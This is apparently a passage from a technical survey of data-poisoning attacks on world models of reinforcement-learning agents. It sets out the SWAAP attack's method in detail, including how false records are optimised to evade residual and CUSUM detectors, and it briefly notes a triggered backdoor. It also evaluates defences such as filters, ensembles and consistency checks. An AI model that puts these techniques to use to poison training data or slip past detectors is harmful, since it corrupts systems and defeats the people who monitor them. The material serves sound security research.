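These methods are hard to apply to a large neural world model. Hu and colleagues point out that the earlier attacks on reinforcement learners suit small or simple environments, and that a given bad policy may not look best under any model close to the truth. Their own attack, SWAAP, works against agents that use deep networks, and they describe it as the first data-poisoning attack on the learned dynamics of such agents.

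Hu and colleagues mainly attack TD-MPC2. They start from a model trained on one million clean transitions and fine-tune it on 5,000 new ones. The attacker can replace the next state in up to 500 (10%) of the new transitions, but leaves the state, action and reward unchanged. The attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights before fine-tuning and its training loss, and can run a clean copy of the environment to collect reference data. Hu and colleagues present this as a worst case.

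The attacker alters records in latent space, replacing the encoded next state with a different list of 512 numbers. That works directly if the buffer stores encoded states. If it stores camera images or joint angles, the attacker has to find an observation that the encoder turns into the desired list, and there may not be one.

The attacker wants the agent to perform badly and does not care how. Let $P$ be the true dynamics, $P_\psi$ the victim's model after fine-tuning, and $J(P, \theta)$ the return that policy $\theta$ earns under dynamics $P$. The attacker chooses the poisoned dataset $\tilde D$ to solve

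$$\min_{\tilde D}\; J\big(P, \theta^*(\psi)\big) + \lambda\, L(P_\psi, P), \qquad \theta^*(\psi) = \arg\max_\theta J(P_\psi, \theta)$$

where $\psi$ is the result of fine-tuning on $\tilde D$. The problem has two levels. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return inside its own model, and the attacker looks for records that make this policy earn little in the real environment. $L$ is the squared prediction error of the poisoned model, and $\lambda$ determines how strongly the attacker tries to keep that error small.

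To solve this directly, the attacker would have to fine-tune the victim again for every candidate dataset. Hu and colleagues avoid that with a two-step attack, which first finds a harmful model without considering data and then creates false records that push the victim towards it.

### Finding a harmful model close to the truth

The attacker starts from a copy of the victim's model and policy and repeats three steps:

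1. Train the policy for 30 steps inside the current model, to estimate how the agent would respond to it.
2. Collect trajectories in the real environment and in the model. From these, estimate how small changes to the model and the policy would affect the real return, the prediction error and the imagined return.
3. Change the model and the policy together, so that the real return and the prediction error fall while the policy stays close to the best one for the model.

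As a result, the policy drifts towards behaviour that fails in reality, and the model changes until that behaviour looks best inside it.

The third step requires a formula for how the imagined return responds to the model's weights. Standard reinforcement learning gives the response to the policy's weights only. For a model that predicts probabilities, Hu and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_\psi J(P_\psi, \theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(R_t + \gamma V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big)\, \nabla_\psi \log P_\psi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

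where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$ is the return the agent can expect from the next state onwards. The formula means that making a transition more likely raises the imagined return in proportion to what the transition is worth. An attacker can thus make a bad action attractive by raising the predicted probability that it leads somewhere valuable. TD-MPC2 predicts a single next state and no probabilities, so it needs a variant that tracks how the value changes as the predicted state moves.

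Every ten rounds, the attacker has an agent plan with the altered model in the real environment. At the end, the attacker keeps a version with both a low return and a small prediction error. The search takes one to two hours on a desktop with one graphics card, and making the false records takes about ten more minutes.

### Turning the harmful model into false records

An attacker who could install the harmful model would be finished at this point. This one can only alter next states, and has to rely on the victim's own training to do the rest. Suppose the attacker shifts the next state of record $i$ by $\Delta_i$, and let $M_i$ describe how the model's prediction for that record responds to each weight. Differentiating the squared-error loss gives

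$$\nabla_\psi \text{loss}_{\text{poisoned}} = \nabla_\psi \text{loss}_{\text{clean}} - 2\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{false}} M_i^{\top} \Delta_i$$

The last term is the extra push on the weights. For the cart, every $M_i$ equals 1, so the push is the sum of the shifts, which is the bias rule in another form. In a network, the direction of each push also matters. 500 pushes of equal size add up to 500 times a single push if they all point the same way, but only about 22 times (the square root of 500) if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel.

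SWAAP lines them up. The attacker selects the 500 records whose true next states lie furthest from the harmful model's predictions. The attacker then adjusts their next states $\tilde s'_i$ to minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\big(1 - \cos(G_{\text{real}}, G_{\text{target}})\big) + \alpha \sum_{i} \Big(\|\tilde s'_i - s'_i\| - \|P_{\psi_0}(s_i, a_i) - s'_i\|\Big)^2$$

$G_{\text{real}}$ is the training gradient that the poisoned dataset produces. $G_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient that would move the clean model $P_{\psi_0}$ towards the harmful one. The attacker estimates this gradient from 50,000 clean transitions. The cosine equals 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. The sum is a penalty that keeps the attack stealthy by holding the distance between the false and the true next state close to the error the clean model already makes on that record. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0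 and 1, sets how much stealth counts.

The model's own inaccuracy gives the attacker room to falsify records. If a false next state is as far from the true one as the clean prediction is, its residual can be at most twice the natural one and may be no larger. A more accurate model should therefore leave less room, other things being equal. But accuracy alone does not predict the damage. The clean model is about equally accurate on two tasks in which a simulated dog walks or runs, yet SWAAP reduced the return by 6% on the walking task and 25% on the running task.

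### Returns after the attack

Hu and colleagues tested twelve simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. The table below gives the mean and standard deviation of the return across seeds for eight of them. For the "random target" column, they replaced the harmful model with a meaningless one that randomly rescales each number in the true next latent state by up to 30%. They then made false records from it in the same way. For the "installed" column, they gave the agent the harmful model directly, which would require a much more powerful attacker. Model-level deviation is the updated model's average relative error on transitions after deployment.

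| Task | No attack | Random target | SWAAP | Harmful model installed | Model-level deviation, no attack → SWAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-run | 637 ± 9 | 607 ± 22 | 478 ± 26 | 270 ± 28 | 0.052 → 0.064 |
| Dog-walk | 798 ± 8 | 794 ± 10 | 748 ± 13 | 523 ± 18 | 0.056 → 0.061 |
| Humanoid-walk | 868 ± 15 | 826 ± 26 | 775 ± 50 | 307 ± 87 | 0.092 → 0.110 |
| Cheetah-run | 838 ± 11 | 830 ± 23 | 806 ± 6 | 389 ± 39 | 0.026 → 0.036 |
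| Reach-hard (muscle-driven hand) | 743 ± 22 | 664 ± 36 | 606 ± 198 | 410 ± 344 | 0.042 → 0.089 |
| Soccer (robot arm) | 1724 ± 9 | 1711 ± 26 | 1479 ± 96 | 1555 ± 102 | 0.033 → 0.064 |
| Push (robot arm) | 1784 ± 13 | 1476 ± 142 | 1641 ± 80 | 1464 ± 154 | 0.080 → 0.171 |
| Stack-cube (robot arm) | 170 ± 16 | 137 ± 13 | 141 ± 18 | 106 ± 23 | 0.044 → 0.077 |

SWAAP lowered the average return on all twelve tasks by 4% to 25%, with a median of about 11%. On cheetah-run the loss was small but consistent, since it was much larger than the spread across seeds. On reach-hard the spread of 198 was larger than the average loss of 137, so the attack must have hurt some runs badly and others very little.

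On push, the random target did more damage than SWAAP, with a return of 1476 against 1641. It also did slightly more on stack-cube, though that difference is well within the spread. Pushing an object to an exact spot may be sensitive to any error in the model, in which case searching for a harmful direction adds nothing. Hu and colleagues also compared SWAAP on push with a simpler attack that shifts each next state towards lower predicted value. SWAAP did more damage than the stronger version of that attack, with a return of 1641 against 1666, but both did less than the random target. The evidence for choosing a harmful model over a random target therefore comes from other tasks, such as dog-run and soccer.

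Hu and colleagues chose these settings to favour stealth ($\alpha$ = 0.99 for humanoid-walk and 0.9 for the other tasks in the table), and weaker penalties often did more damage. They measured stealth by data-level deviation, the average relative residual of the incoming data against the clean model before training. It rose by at most 0.006 on any of the twelve tasks, and in two tasks they checked, a sequential test on the residuals did little better than chance. The model-level deviation was a clearer sign of the attack and roughly doubled on reach-hard, soccer and push, but an operator can measure it only once the poisoned model is in use.

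The attacker's choice of records also matters. On humanoid-walk, the agent's return was 822 ± 13 when the attacker altered 500 randomly selected records, compared with 775 ± 50 when the attacker altered the records furthest from the harmful model's predictions. That choice accounts for about half of the loss on this task.

Installing the harmful model usually did far more harm than poisoning, because a few hundred altered records move the victim only part of the way towards that model. Hu and colleagues measured this on humanoid-walk with a much stronger attack, poisoning 30% of the records and setting $\alpha$ to 0.1. Fine-tuning reduced the victim's deviation from the harmful model by only about a quarter, from 0.15 to 0.11.

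### Poisoned share, buffer size and planning horizon

Further tests on humanoid-walk show what drives the damage. Their figures are not comparable with the table above, because the spread is across evaluation episodes instead of training runs and some settings differ. The test that varied the poisoned share used $\alpha$ = 0.9, which is why a 10% share does much more harm here than in the table.

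| Poisoned share of 5,000 records | Return | Model-level deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 866 ± 57 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 844 ± 94 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 739 ± 172 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 521 ± 332 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 317 ± 339 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 242 ± 305 | 0.19 |

The extra model error grows roughly in proportion to the share of false records up to 20%, as the bias rule would suggest. The return, however, hardly changes at 1%, falls steeply between 5% and 20%, and then levels off. We would expect this if a plan works despite small errors but fails once they pass a threshold. The spread of more than 300 at 10% also fits this explanation, since it means the agent walked well in some episodes and failed in others.

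Adding clean data helped less than expected. Hu and colleagues kept the number of false records at 500 and enlarged the buffer from 5,000 to 25,000 records, which cut the poisoned share from 10% to 2%. The return rose only from 521 ± 332 to 679 ± 234. With 10,000 records, and so a 5% share, the return was 540 ± 348, well below the 739 ± 172 measured at the same share in the 5,000-record buffer. If the poisoned share of the whole buffer alone determined the return, these two figures would be similar. A larger buffer means more training steps in each pass, so the weights may move further in total. It may also be that clean records from other situations do little to correct a prediction that is wrong in one region. The spreads are wide, so part of the difference may be chance.

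The planning horizon had the largest effect. In a separate test, the planner compared 1,024 candidate plans at each decision. When it planned three steps ahead, the attack reduced the return from 875 ± 63 to 656 ± 192, a loss of 25%. At six steps, the return fell from 812 ± 91 to 87 ± 147, a loss of 89%. Errors compound over a longer plan, so the same poisoned model does much more harm. The six-step results do not fit Hu and colleagues' description of the attack as slightly less effective at longer horizons. Their description is true at nine steps with fewer candidates, where even the clean agent barely walks and its return cannot fall much further.

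Hu and colleagues also tested two changes to the attack. In the first, they copied the harmful model's predictions directly into the selected records without lining up the gradients, and the return was 727 ± 205, compared with 521 ± 332 when the gradients were lined up. In the second, they restricted the search for a harmful model to the moments when the choice of action matters most. The return stayed at 825 ± 106 when they used only the top 10% of moments and was 669 ± 242 when they used the top half. The damage on this task seems to come more from many small distortions than from a few decisive ones.

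Hu and colleagues tested two variants that are relevant to possible defences. When they made each false state agree with the record that follows it, the attack became weaker but still worked. When the victim discarded the records with the largest residuals during training, the damage increased.

### Other models and less informed attackers

There is little evidence outside TD-MPC2. Hu and colleagues adapted SWAAP to DINO-WM, Zhou and colleagues' model for planning towards a goal image, and tested it on a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Installing the harmful model directly lowered the success rate from 92% to 72%. Poisoning 15% of the fine-tuning records lowered it to 77%, which is closer to the effect of direct installation than poisoning came on most TD-MPC2 tasks. These results cover only one task, and Hu and colleagues call them early.

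They also tested an attacker who does not know the victim's weights or its task. This attacker trains a substitute model on the soccer task alone and uses it to make false records as raw observations. The victim is a different model with its own encoder, and it was trained on many tasks. Its return fell from 1380 ± 382 to 1115 ± 442 on soccer and from 1290 ± 609 to 1064 ± 692 on push. The average losses are close to 20%, but they are smaller than the spread across episodes. The attacker also used a weak stealth penalty ($\alpha$ = 0.1), which made the attack easier to detect in other tests. The results suggest that an attacker does not need exact knowledge of the weights and encoder to lower the victim's return, but they don't show whether such an attacker could also stay hidden.

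All of these experiments were run in simulation, and the attacker only tried to lower the return. No experiment has shown that SWAAP can make an agent take a particular action at a chosen moment. Other attacks do this in different ways, including the transition hijacking of Rathbun and colleagues. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) altered a world model's weights before its release. A visual trigger then led the victim's own planner or newly trained policy to take the attacker's chosen action in up to 100% of triggered steps in the strongest settings.

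## Checking each record against the model's prediction

A defender can inspect new records before the model learns from them. The simplest inspection is a *residual filter*. It computes each record's residual against a reference model $P_{\text{ref}}$, which the defender trusts, and rejects the record if

$$\|s' - P_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\| > \tau$$

The defender usually sets the threshold $\tau$ using records from a period without attacks, for instance so that 95% of them pass. Suppose the reference model predicts that each command moves the cart 1.00 m, and $\tau$ is 0.20 m. The filter accepts displacements between 0.80 m and 1.20 m, and rejects a record in which the cart rolls backwards.

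The case for such a filter rests on three premises:

1. False records have large residuals.
2. True records have small residuals.
3. The reference model is accurate, and the attacker has no influence on it.

If all three hold, some threshold separates the false records from the true ones. To see how they can fail, let $P(s,a)$ be the true next state and split the difference inside the residual into its causes:

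$$s' - P_{\text{ref}}(s,a) = \underbrace{P(s,a) - P_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{\eta}_{\text{sensor noise}} + \underbrace{\Delta}_{\text{falsification}}$$

The filter measures only the length of the sum of the model error and $\Delta$. A false record passes if $\Delta$ is small or partly cancels the model error, and a true record fails if the model error alone exceeds the threshold.

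### False records that look ordinary

Even a crude filter forces the attacker to inject more false records. To lower the estimate for the cart to 0.98 m, the attacker needs ten records of 0.80 m instead of one that shows the cart rolling backwards.

Attackers who ignore the filter are also easier to notice. Hu and colleagues compared SWAAP with a simple attack on the push task. The stronger version of the simple attack raised the data-level deviation from 0.0799 to 0.0983, while SWAAP raised it only to 0.0805.

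Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied attackers who design false data to get past a filter. They attacked linear classifiers that sort emails or film reviews into two classes, so the results apply to world models only by analogy. Of the five filters they tested, the most similar to a residual filter is the loss filter, which discards the points that a trained model fits worst. The others discard points that are far from the average of their class, far from that average along the line joining the two class averages, far from their nearest neighbours, or outside the main directions in which the data vary.

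Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, which was more than the 3% the attacker could add. The error rate still rose from 3% to 24% on a set of spam emails and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, because the designers of those attacks had not taken any defence into account.

The new attacks use two methods. The first is to place the false points close together. A filter that looks for isolated points misses them because each has false neighbours. The loss filter also fails, because it trains its model on the whole dataset, including the false points, and a model can reduce its loss considerably by fitting a tight group. For two common kinds of linear classifier, Koh and colleagues proved that if the filter's acceptance region is fixed and convex (without dents or holes), two distinct points,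 one in each class and repeated as often as necessary, can achieve whatever a more varied set of the same size can. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

In the second method, the attacker works out which points the filter accepts and searches among them for the most harmful ones. In one version, the attacker first finds *decoy parameters*, a classifier that fits the training data well but does badly on new data, and then looks for accepted points that lead the victim to that classifier. SWAAP similarly searches for a harmful model, then uses false records to push the victim towards it. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that filters of this type assume false data lie far from clean data, and that an attacker can optimise against that assumption.

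A defender can avoid part of this problem by computing the residuals before the model trains on the new batch, so that false records in the batch cannot lower their own residuals by changing the model. This does not stop an attacker who already knows what the model will predict.

### Adding up small excesses

A slightly large residual on one record may be chance, but the same excess on a hundred records in a row probably isn't. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard test for small, persistent changes. Hu and colleagues applied it to residuals as follows. Let $x_t$ be the residual of record $t$ and $m_x$ the median residual on clean data. Starting from $S_0 = 0$, the detector computes

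$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - m_x - \kappa\big)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a limit. The *allowance* $\kappa$ is the excess that the detector forgives at every step. Hu and colleagues set it in proportion to the median distance of the clean residuals from their own median, so a few extreme records hardly affect it. The maximum with zero prevents a long run of good records from building up credit that an attacker could later use.

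With an allowance of 0.05 and an alarm limit of 0.5, if every residual is 0.10 above the median, the sum grows by 0.05 per step and reaches the limit at the tenth step. But suppose only one record in ten has this excess and the other nine lie exactly at the median. The sum then rises to 0.05 at each false record and falls back to zero at the next true one, so it never triggers the alarm, however long the attack lasts.

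The attacker can use a much larger excess without being caught. With an excess of 0.50 on every tenth record, the sum jumps to 0.45, and the nine true records bring it back to zero before the next false one. The defender could reduce the allowance, but then harmless fluctuations in real residuals would add up and trigger an alarm. CUSUM is therefore best at finding long, unbroken runs of slightly odd records, which an attacker who controls a tenth of the buffer can avoid producing.

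### How the detector did against SWAAP

Hu and colleagues calibrated the detector on 50,000 clean transitions from each of two tasks. They scored each trajectory by its highest $S_t$ and chose a limit meant to flag 5% of clean trajectories. The table below also gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The stealth weight $\alpha$ comes from SWAAP's objective, and higher values make the attacker more careful to avoid detection.

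| Task | Stealth weight $\alpha$ | AUC | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.1 | 0.864 | 20 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Push | 0.5 | 0.550 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Push | 0.9 | 0.509 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.1 | 0.665 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.5 | 0.530 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.9 | 0.520 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
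| Humanoid-walk | 0.99 | 0.520 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

On push, the detector clearly picks up the aggressive attack, although it misses 30 of the 50 poisoned trajectories. It is close to useless against the stealthy attack.

The humanoid-walk results are much weaker evidence, because Hu and colleagues tested only ten clean and ten poisoned trajectories. With samples that small, a detector that guesses at random would typically have an AUC about 0.13 away from 0.5, compared with about 0.06 for the push samples. The AUC of 0.520 is therefore compatible with both random guessing and a moderately good detector. Even the 0.665 for the aggressive attack could easily be due to chance.

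Hu and colleagues also plotted the 500 false next states on humanoid-walk along the two directions in which the latent states vary most. The false states largely overlapped with the true ones. This overlap rules out only the most obvious outliers, because the plot reduces each latent state from 512 numbers to two.

A more serious limitation is the choice of reference model. The detector computed its residuals with the victim's model from before the fine-tuning, and SWAAP's stealth penalty uses the same model to limit how far each next state may move. The attacker could in effect test its changes against the detector's own reference. This is a reasonable worst case, but Hu and colleagues did not test the detector with an independent reference model that the attacker could not access.

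A rough calculation suggests that an independent reference might help. Suppose the reference model is normally wrong by a distance $r$, and the attacker shifts a next state by the same distance. If the attacker knows the model's error, the shift can point in a direction that leaves the residual at $r$. Against a second model, equally accurate but with errors in unrelated directions, the shift will usually be at about right angles to the error. By Pythagoras, the residual is then

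$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

Whether a 41% excess on a tenth of the records is detectable depends on how much the residuals normally vary. The second model's errors may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. Wang and colleagues point out that shared data and internal representations can make several components of a system fail together. A second model trained on the same logs with the same encoder would probably make many of the same mistakes as the first. A model with its own encoder needs the raw observations, so a defender whose buffer stores only encoded states can't use one.

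### True records that look false

The assumption that true records have small residuals fails whenever the agent meets something new. When a cart first reaches a wet stretch of track, its records will have large residuals, and it needs to learn from those records most.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, used a world model to detect such changes. Their experiments had no attacker. They introduced sudden, lasting changes into simulated environments and asked how quickly an agent could notice them. Most of the experiments used DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, which estimates the latent state $z$ from the current image $x$ and a summary $h$ of what came before. Their detector flags a step if

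$$D\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h)\big] > D\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0)\big] - D\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0,x)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $h_0$ is an empty history. The left side is the surprise, which measures how far the new image moves the model from what it expected. The right side measures how much closer the model gets to its final estimate with the image alone than with no information. In a familiar environment, a trained model's surprise should be smaller than the right side. Both sides come from the model, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

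In unchanged environments, the detector's false-alarm rate was at most 1%. Its ability to recognise real changes varied widely. When cars became invisible in the road-crossing game Freeway, the AUC was at least 0.99. Lower friction, the change most like a slippery floor, gave an AUC of 0.96 for a simulated two-legged walker but only 0.75 for a humanoid, with average detection delays of 17 and 60 steps respectively. Changes in damping for a four-legged runner gave 0.51, about as good as guessing. A change in physics can evidently matter to a robot without departing noticeably from its world model's predictions, and a careful attacker needs false experience that does the same.

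In another test, the agent had learned to cross a small grid from left to right, go through a door and reach a goal. Zollicoffer and colleagues then disabled the goal and counted only contact with the disabled goal as novel. The detector's accuracy was 49%, because it also flagged normal situations that the agent had never explored, such as looking back through an open door. When they trained the agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 91%. A filter that made the same mistake would discard true records from the places the agent has visited least, so the world model could not learn from them.

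Novelty detection and poison filtering also call for opposite responses to the same signal. On Domberg and Schildbach's model car, a jump in the residual triggered the fine-tuning that ended the crashes. A residual filter with a similar threshold would have discarded the records needed for that fine-tuning. Neither response is always right, because real change and tampering can produce the same residual. Better models would make the two somewhat easier to tell apart. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025), which uses novelty detection to improve planning, leaves the effect of the world model's quality to future research.

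### Asking several models

One possible way out is to train several models and see whether they agree. Suppose the defender trains $K$ models from different starting weights, or on different parts of the data, and computes the average distance of their predictions from the mean prediction $\bar P$:

$$U(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\|P_k(s,a) - \bar P(s,a)\big\|$$

The models in a group, called an ensemble, usually agree where they had plenty of training data and disagree where they had little. Wang and colleagues describe ensembles as a way to represent uncertainty about the model, as opposed to randomness in the environment.

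Suppose three models of the cart predict displacements of 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01 m on the familiar flat track, and 0.70, 1.00 and 1.30 m on a ramp that the cart has hardly used. A new record gives a displacement of 0.70 m. This is suspicious on the flat track, where it contradicts all three models, but a defender has little reason to reject it on the ramp, where it matches one of them. A filter that widens its threshold where the models disagree would flag the record on the flat track and accept it on the ramp.

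The formula for $U$, however, does not contain the recorded next state $s'$. Disagreement measures how well the models have learned a situation, so it is the same for true and false records of that situation. A filter that tolerates larger errors on the ramp also lets in false records from the ramp, so an attacker would put them there, but a strict filter prevents the cart from learning about the ramp at all. If rain wets the flat track, all three models still agree on about 1.00 m while the true displacement is 0.70 m, so the true record looks the same as an obviously false one.

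Zollicoffer and colleagues compared their detector with RIQN, an older one that uses an ensemble, in this case of five models, though they did not test disagreement between models directly. RIQN measures how far the ensemble's predictions are from the actual observation, then runs CUSUM separately on each feature of the observation. It often raised the alarm sooner on robot control tasks. After a small disturbance to a cart balancing a pole, for instance, it took about 6 steps on average, compared with 52 for the new detector. But it also raised false alarms at an average rate of 28% on the control tasks and 31% on the Atari games, even though Zollicoffer and colleagues had tuned its settings for each environment. Some of its speed probably comes from how readily it raises alarms. The researchers were also presenting a competing method, so a specialist in RIQN might get better results with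 it.

An ensemble also offers less protection if all its members learn from the same stream. After one poisoned update, the models may all agree on the false value, so that true records look suspicious.

### A reference that learns from what it accepts

To keep the filter up to date as the world changes, a defender will update the reference model from the records that pass. This lets an attacker shift the reference model in small steps, each of which passes the filter.

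Suppose the cart uses its latest estimate $m$ as the reference and rejects displacements that differ from it by more than 0.20 m. The attacker controls 10% of the records and always submits the lowest displacement that will pass, $m - 0.20$. Each update then gives

$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.9 \times 1.00 + 0.1 \times (m - 0.20) = 0.88 + 0.1\,m$$

The estimate starts at 1.00 m, drops to 0.98 m, and settles at about 0.978 m, where the upward pull of the ninety true records balances the downward pull of the ten false ones. The filter limits the error to just over 2 cm but does not stop the attack.

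In a place the cart rarely visits, the attacker may supply every record. If the model is flexible enough to learn that place separately, genuine records from elsewhere don't correct its estimate there, and each update lowers it by the full 0.20 m. After five updates, all based on records the filter accepted, the estimate has fallen from 1.00 m to zero, and the model predicts that the cart can't move there at all.

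The tipping point between these cases comes when the attacker controls half of the local records. If the attacker controls 60%, the estimate falls to 0.88, 0.81 and then 0.76 m. The true displacement of 1.00 m then differs from the reference by more than 0.20 m, so the filter rejects the true records and accepts only false ones. After that, the estimate drops by 0.20 m per update, as if the attacker controlled all the records.

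Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, mathematically analyzed a detector of the same form. It keeps the average of $n$ past data points, accepts a new point if it lies within a radius $r$ of that average, and then updates the average. Companies use such detectors to spot malicious web requests. The attacker knows everything about the detector but can only add data, and wants to move the average far enough for a malicious request to pass as normal. The best strategy is to place each point at the edge of the accepted region in the desired direction, as the cart's attacker did.

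How far this moves the average, measured in radii, depends on what the detector remembers and how much of the data the attacker supplies:

| Detector and attacker | Movement of the average, in radii |
|---|---|
| Fixed memory of $n$ points, attacker supplies all $i$ new points | $i/n$ |
| Unlimited memory, starting from $n$ points, attacker supplies all $i$ new points | At most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ |
| Fixed memory, attacker supplies a share $\nu$ | At most $\nu/(1-\nu)$ on average, however long the attack lasts |

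For the cart, one radius is 0.20 m, so a share of 10% gives $0.1/0.9 \times 0.20$ m, which is the 2.2 cm found above. The last row assumes the detector keeps accepting the true points, so it does not apply once the estimate passes the tipping point.

A detector that keeps all its old data is much harder to shift gradually than one with a fixed memory. If the detector keeps only 100 points at a time, an attacker who supplies every new point needs 500 to move the average by five radii. If it starts with 100 points and never discards any, the attacker needs at least 14,700. But as Kloft and Laskov note, a detector that never discards data adapts poorly to real change, and adapting to change is the reason for learning online.

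Kloft and Laskov propose to let the detector forget but watch for rising false alarms. If the detector starts to reject too many harmless points, the operator stops the updates and restores an earlier, safe version. If $\beta$ is the false-alarm rate at which this happens, the average movement can be at most

$$\frac{\nu + \beta(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\beta)}$$

For a share of 10% and a limit of 0.5%, this comes to 0.117 radii, or 2.3 cm for the cart. The rule doesn't prevent the first 2 cm, but it catches the runaway case, because the false-alarm rate rises sharply as soon as the filter begins to reject true records. To measure that rate, the defender needs records that are definitely true. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough for a reliable estimate. This doesn't help in a place where the attacker supplies all the new data, so the defender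 there needs older records from the same place.

A test of the theory used real web traffic and attacks generated by a standard security-testing tool. If the attacker supplied all the new data, replacing at most 35% of the 250 training points was enough to get an attack accepted. If the attacker controlled only part of the traffic, the formula predicted that the minimum share needed would range from 5.5% to 15.2% across the twenty types of attack. For one type with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at a share of 14% and succeeded at 16%.

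The agreement is impressive, but a detector that takes averages is much simpler than a neural network. In a network, records from one region can also change predictions in another. The defender also may not know what share of the records in a region is poisoned. Hu and colleagues poisoned a single round of fine-tuning, so their results don't show how far SWAAP could move a filtered world model over many rounds.

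### A reference that never learns

The defender can stop the drift by freezing the reference model. If the cart's filter always compares displacements with 1.00 m, no false record below 0.80 m can pass. Then, regardless of the number of updates, an attacker who controls 10% of the records can't push the estimate below 0.98 m, and one who controls all of them can't push it below 0.80 m.

If the floor turns slippery and each command moves the cart only 0.70 m, every true record has a residual of 0.30 m, and the frozen filter rejects them all. The model still predicts 1.00 m per command, so a plan of ten commands ends 3 m short. False records between 0.80 and 1.20 m still pass. If an attacker adds ten records of 1.20 m, they are the only ones left after filtering, even if they were a small share of the batch. The updated model then predicts 12 m for a plan that moves the cart 7 m.

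A reference that learns would not necessarily do better. If the floor changes overnight, a learning reference that still predicts 1.00 m rejects the true records, just as the frozen one does. If the floor gradually becomes more slippery, so that the displacement falls by 10 cm between updates, the learning reference follows it down to 0.70 m. It would also follow the same sequence of records if an attacker supplied them on a dry floor. Counting false alarms on old records does not distinguish a real change from an attack either, because a correct model of the slippery floor would flag records from the dry one.

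Operators can at least avoid making the choice automatically. They can quarantine rejected records instead of deleting them, so a correct batch is still available if the floor turns out to be wet. Until someone has checked, the cart can drive slowly and measure its position after every command, which limits the error to 30 cm per move instead of letting errors add up to 3 m.

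## Checking records against each other, the sensors and physical law

A residual filter compares a record with one model's prediction, so an attacker who knows the model can imitate a normal record. A defender can instead compare the record with other evidence about the same event. Pieces of evidence are *consistent* if they agree, and their agreement is evidence that the record is genuine if an attacker would have to falsify them together. For the cart, the evidence might include the logged position, a picture from a ceiling camera, the energy the motor used and the starting position in the next record.

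A record can be far from the model's prediction and still be consistent with other evidence. If the track is wet and the cart moves only 0.70 m, the model's prediction is wrong, but a camera and a laser rangefinder can both confirm the record. Consistency checks can therefore keep some of the true records that a residual filter would discard. A record can also be close to the prediction but inconsistent, as when it gives a displacement of 0.98 m and the next record starts 1.00 m along the track.

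These checks are harder to defeat when the attacker needs more separate kinds of access. If two sensors send their readings through the same logging program, an attacker who controls that program can change both sets of readings at once.

Hu and colleagues tested SWAAP against only one of the checks below, the comparison of successive states. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates secret test signals with a learned model of camera images. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) studies statistical checks on linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action, plus random noise.

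| Check | Evidence that has to agree | Tested on a learned world model? |
|---|---|---|
| Successive states | The next state in one record and the current state in the following one | Yes, by Hu and colleagues, on one simulated task |
| Physical limits | The recorded motion and the known limits of the machine | Not in the SWAAP experiments |
| Independent sensors | Readings of one event from separate devices | Not in the SWAAP experiments |
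| Inferred action | The logged action and the action that would explain the outcome | Not in the SWAAP experiments. Russo tested a related check on linear systems. |
| Private test signal | A secret variation in the action and the recorded outcome | Yes, by Parameshwaran and colleagues, but to detect replayed images during operation, not to screen training data |
| Repeat trial | The record and a new attempt under trusted observation | Not in the SWAAP experiments |

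### Successive states

In a trajectory, each record's next state must equal the current state of the record after it, so $s'_t = s_{t+1}$. Suppose one of the cart's records runs from 5.00 to 6.00 m and the next runs from 6.00 to 7.00 m. If an attacker changes the first record's next state to 5.80 m, the second record still starts at 6.00 m. A program can find the mismatch by comparing the two stored numbers, without a model or a threshold. But this check requires the records in their original order, and Hu and colleagues note that developers commonly treat fine-tuning data as a collection of separate transitions.

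The attacker can pass the check by writing 5.80 m in both places. The two displacements are then 0.80 m and 1.20 m, and their average is still 1.00 m, so the cart's model learns nothing false. To make every displacement 0.80 m, the attacker has to move each later position further from the truth, by 20 cm, then 40 cm, and so on. After ten commands the recorded position is 2 m short, and one trusted measurement at the end of the run would expose the error. A flexible model is easier to attack because it can learn different displacements in different places, so the false 0.80 m can lie near the loading dock and the compensating 1.20 m somewhere harmless.

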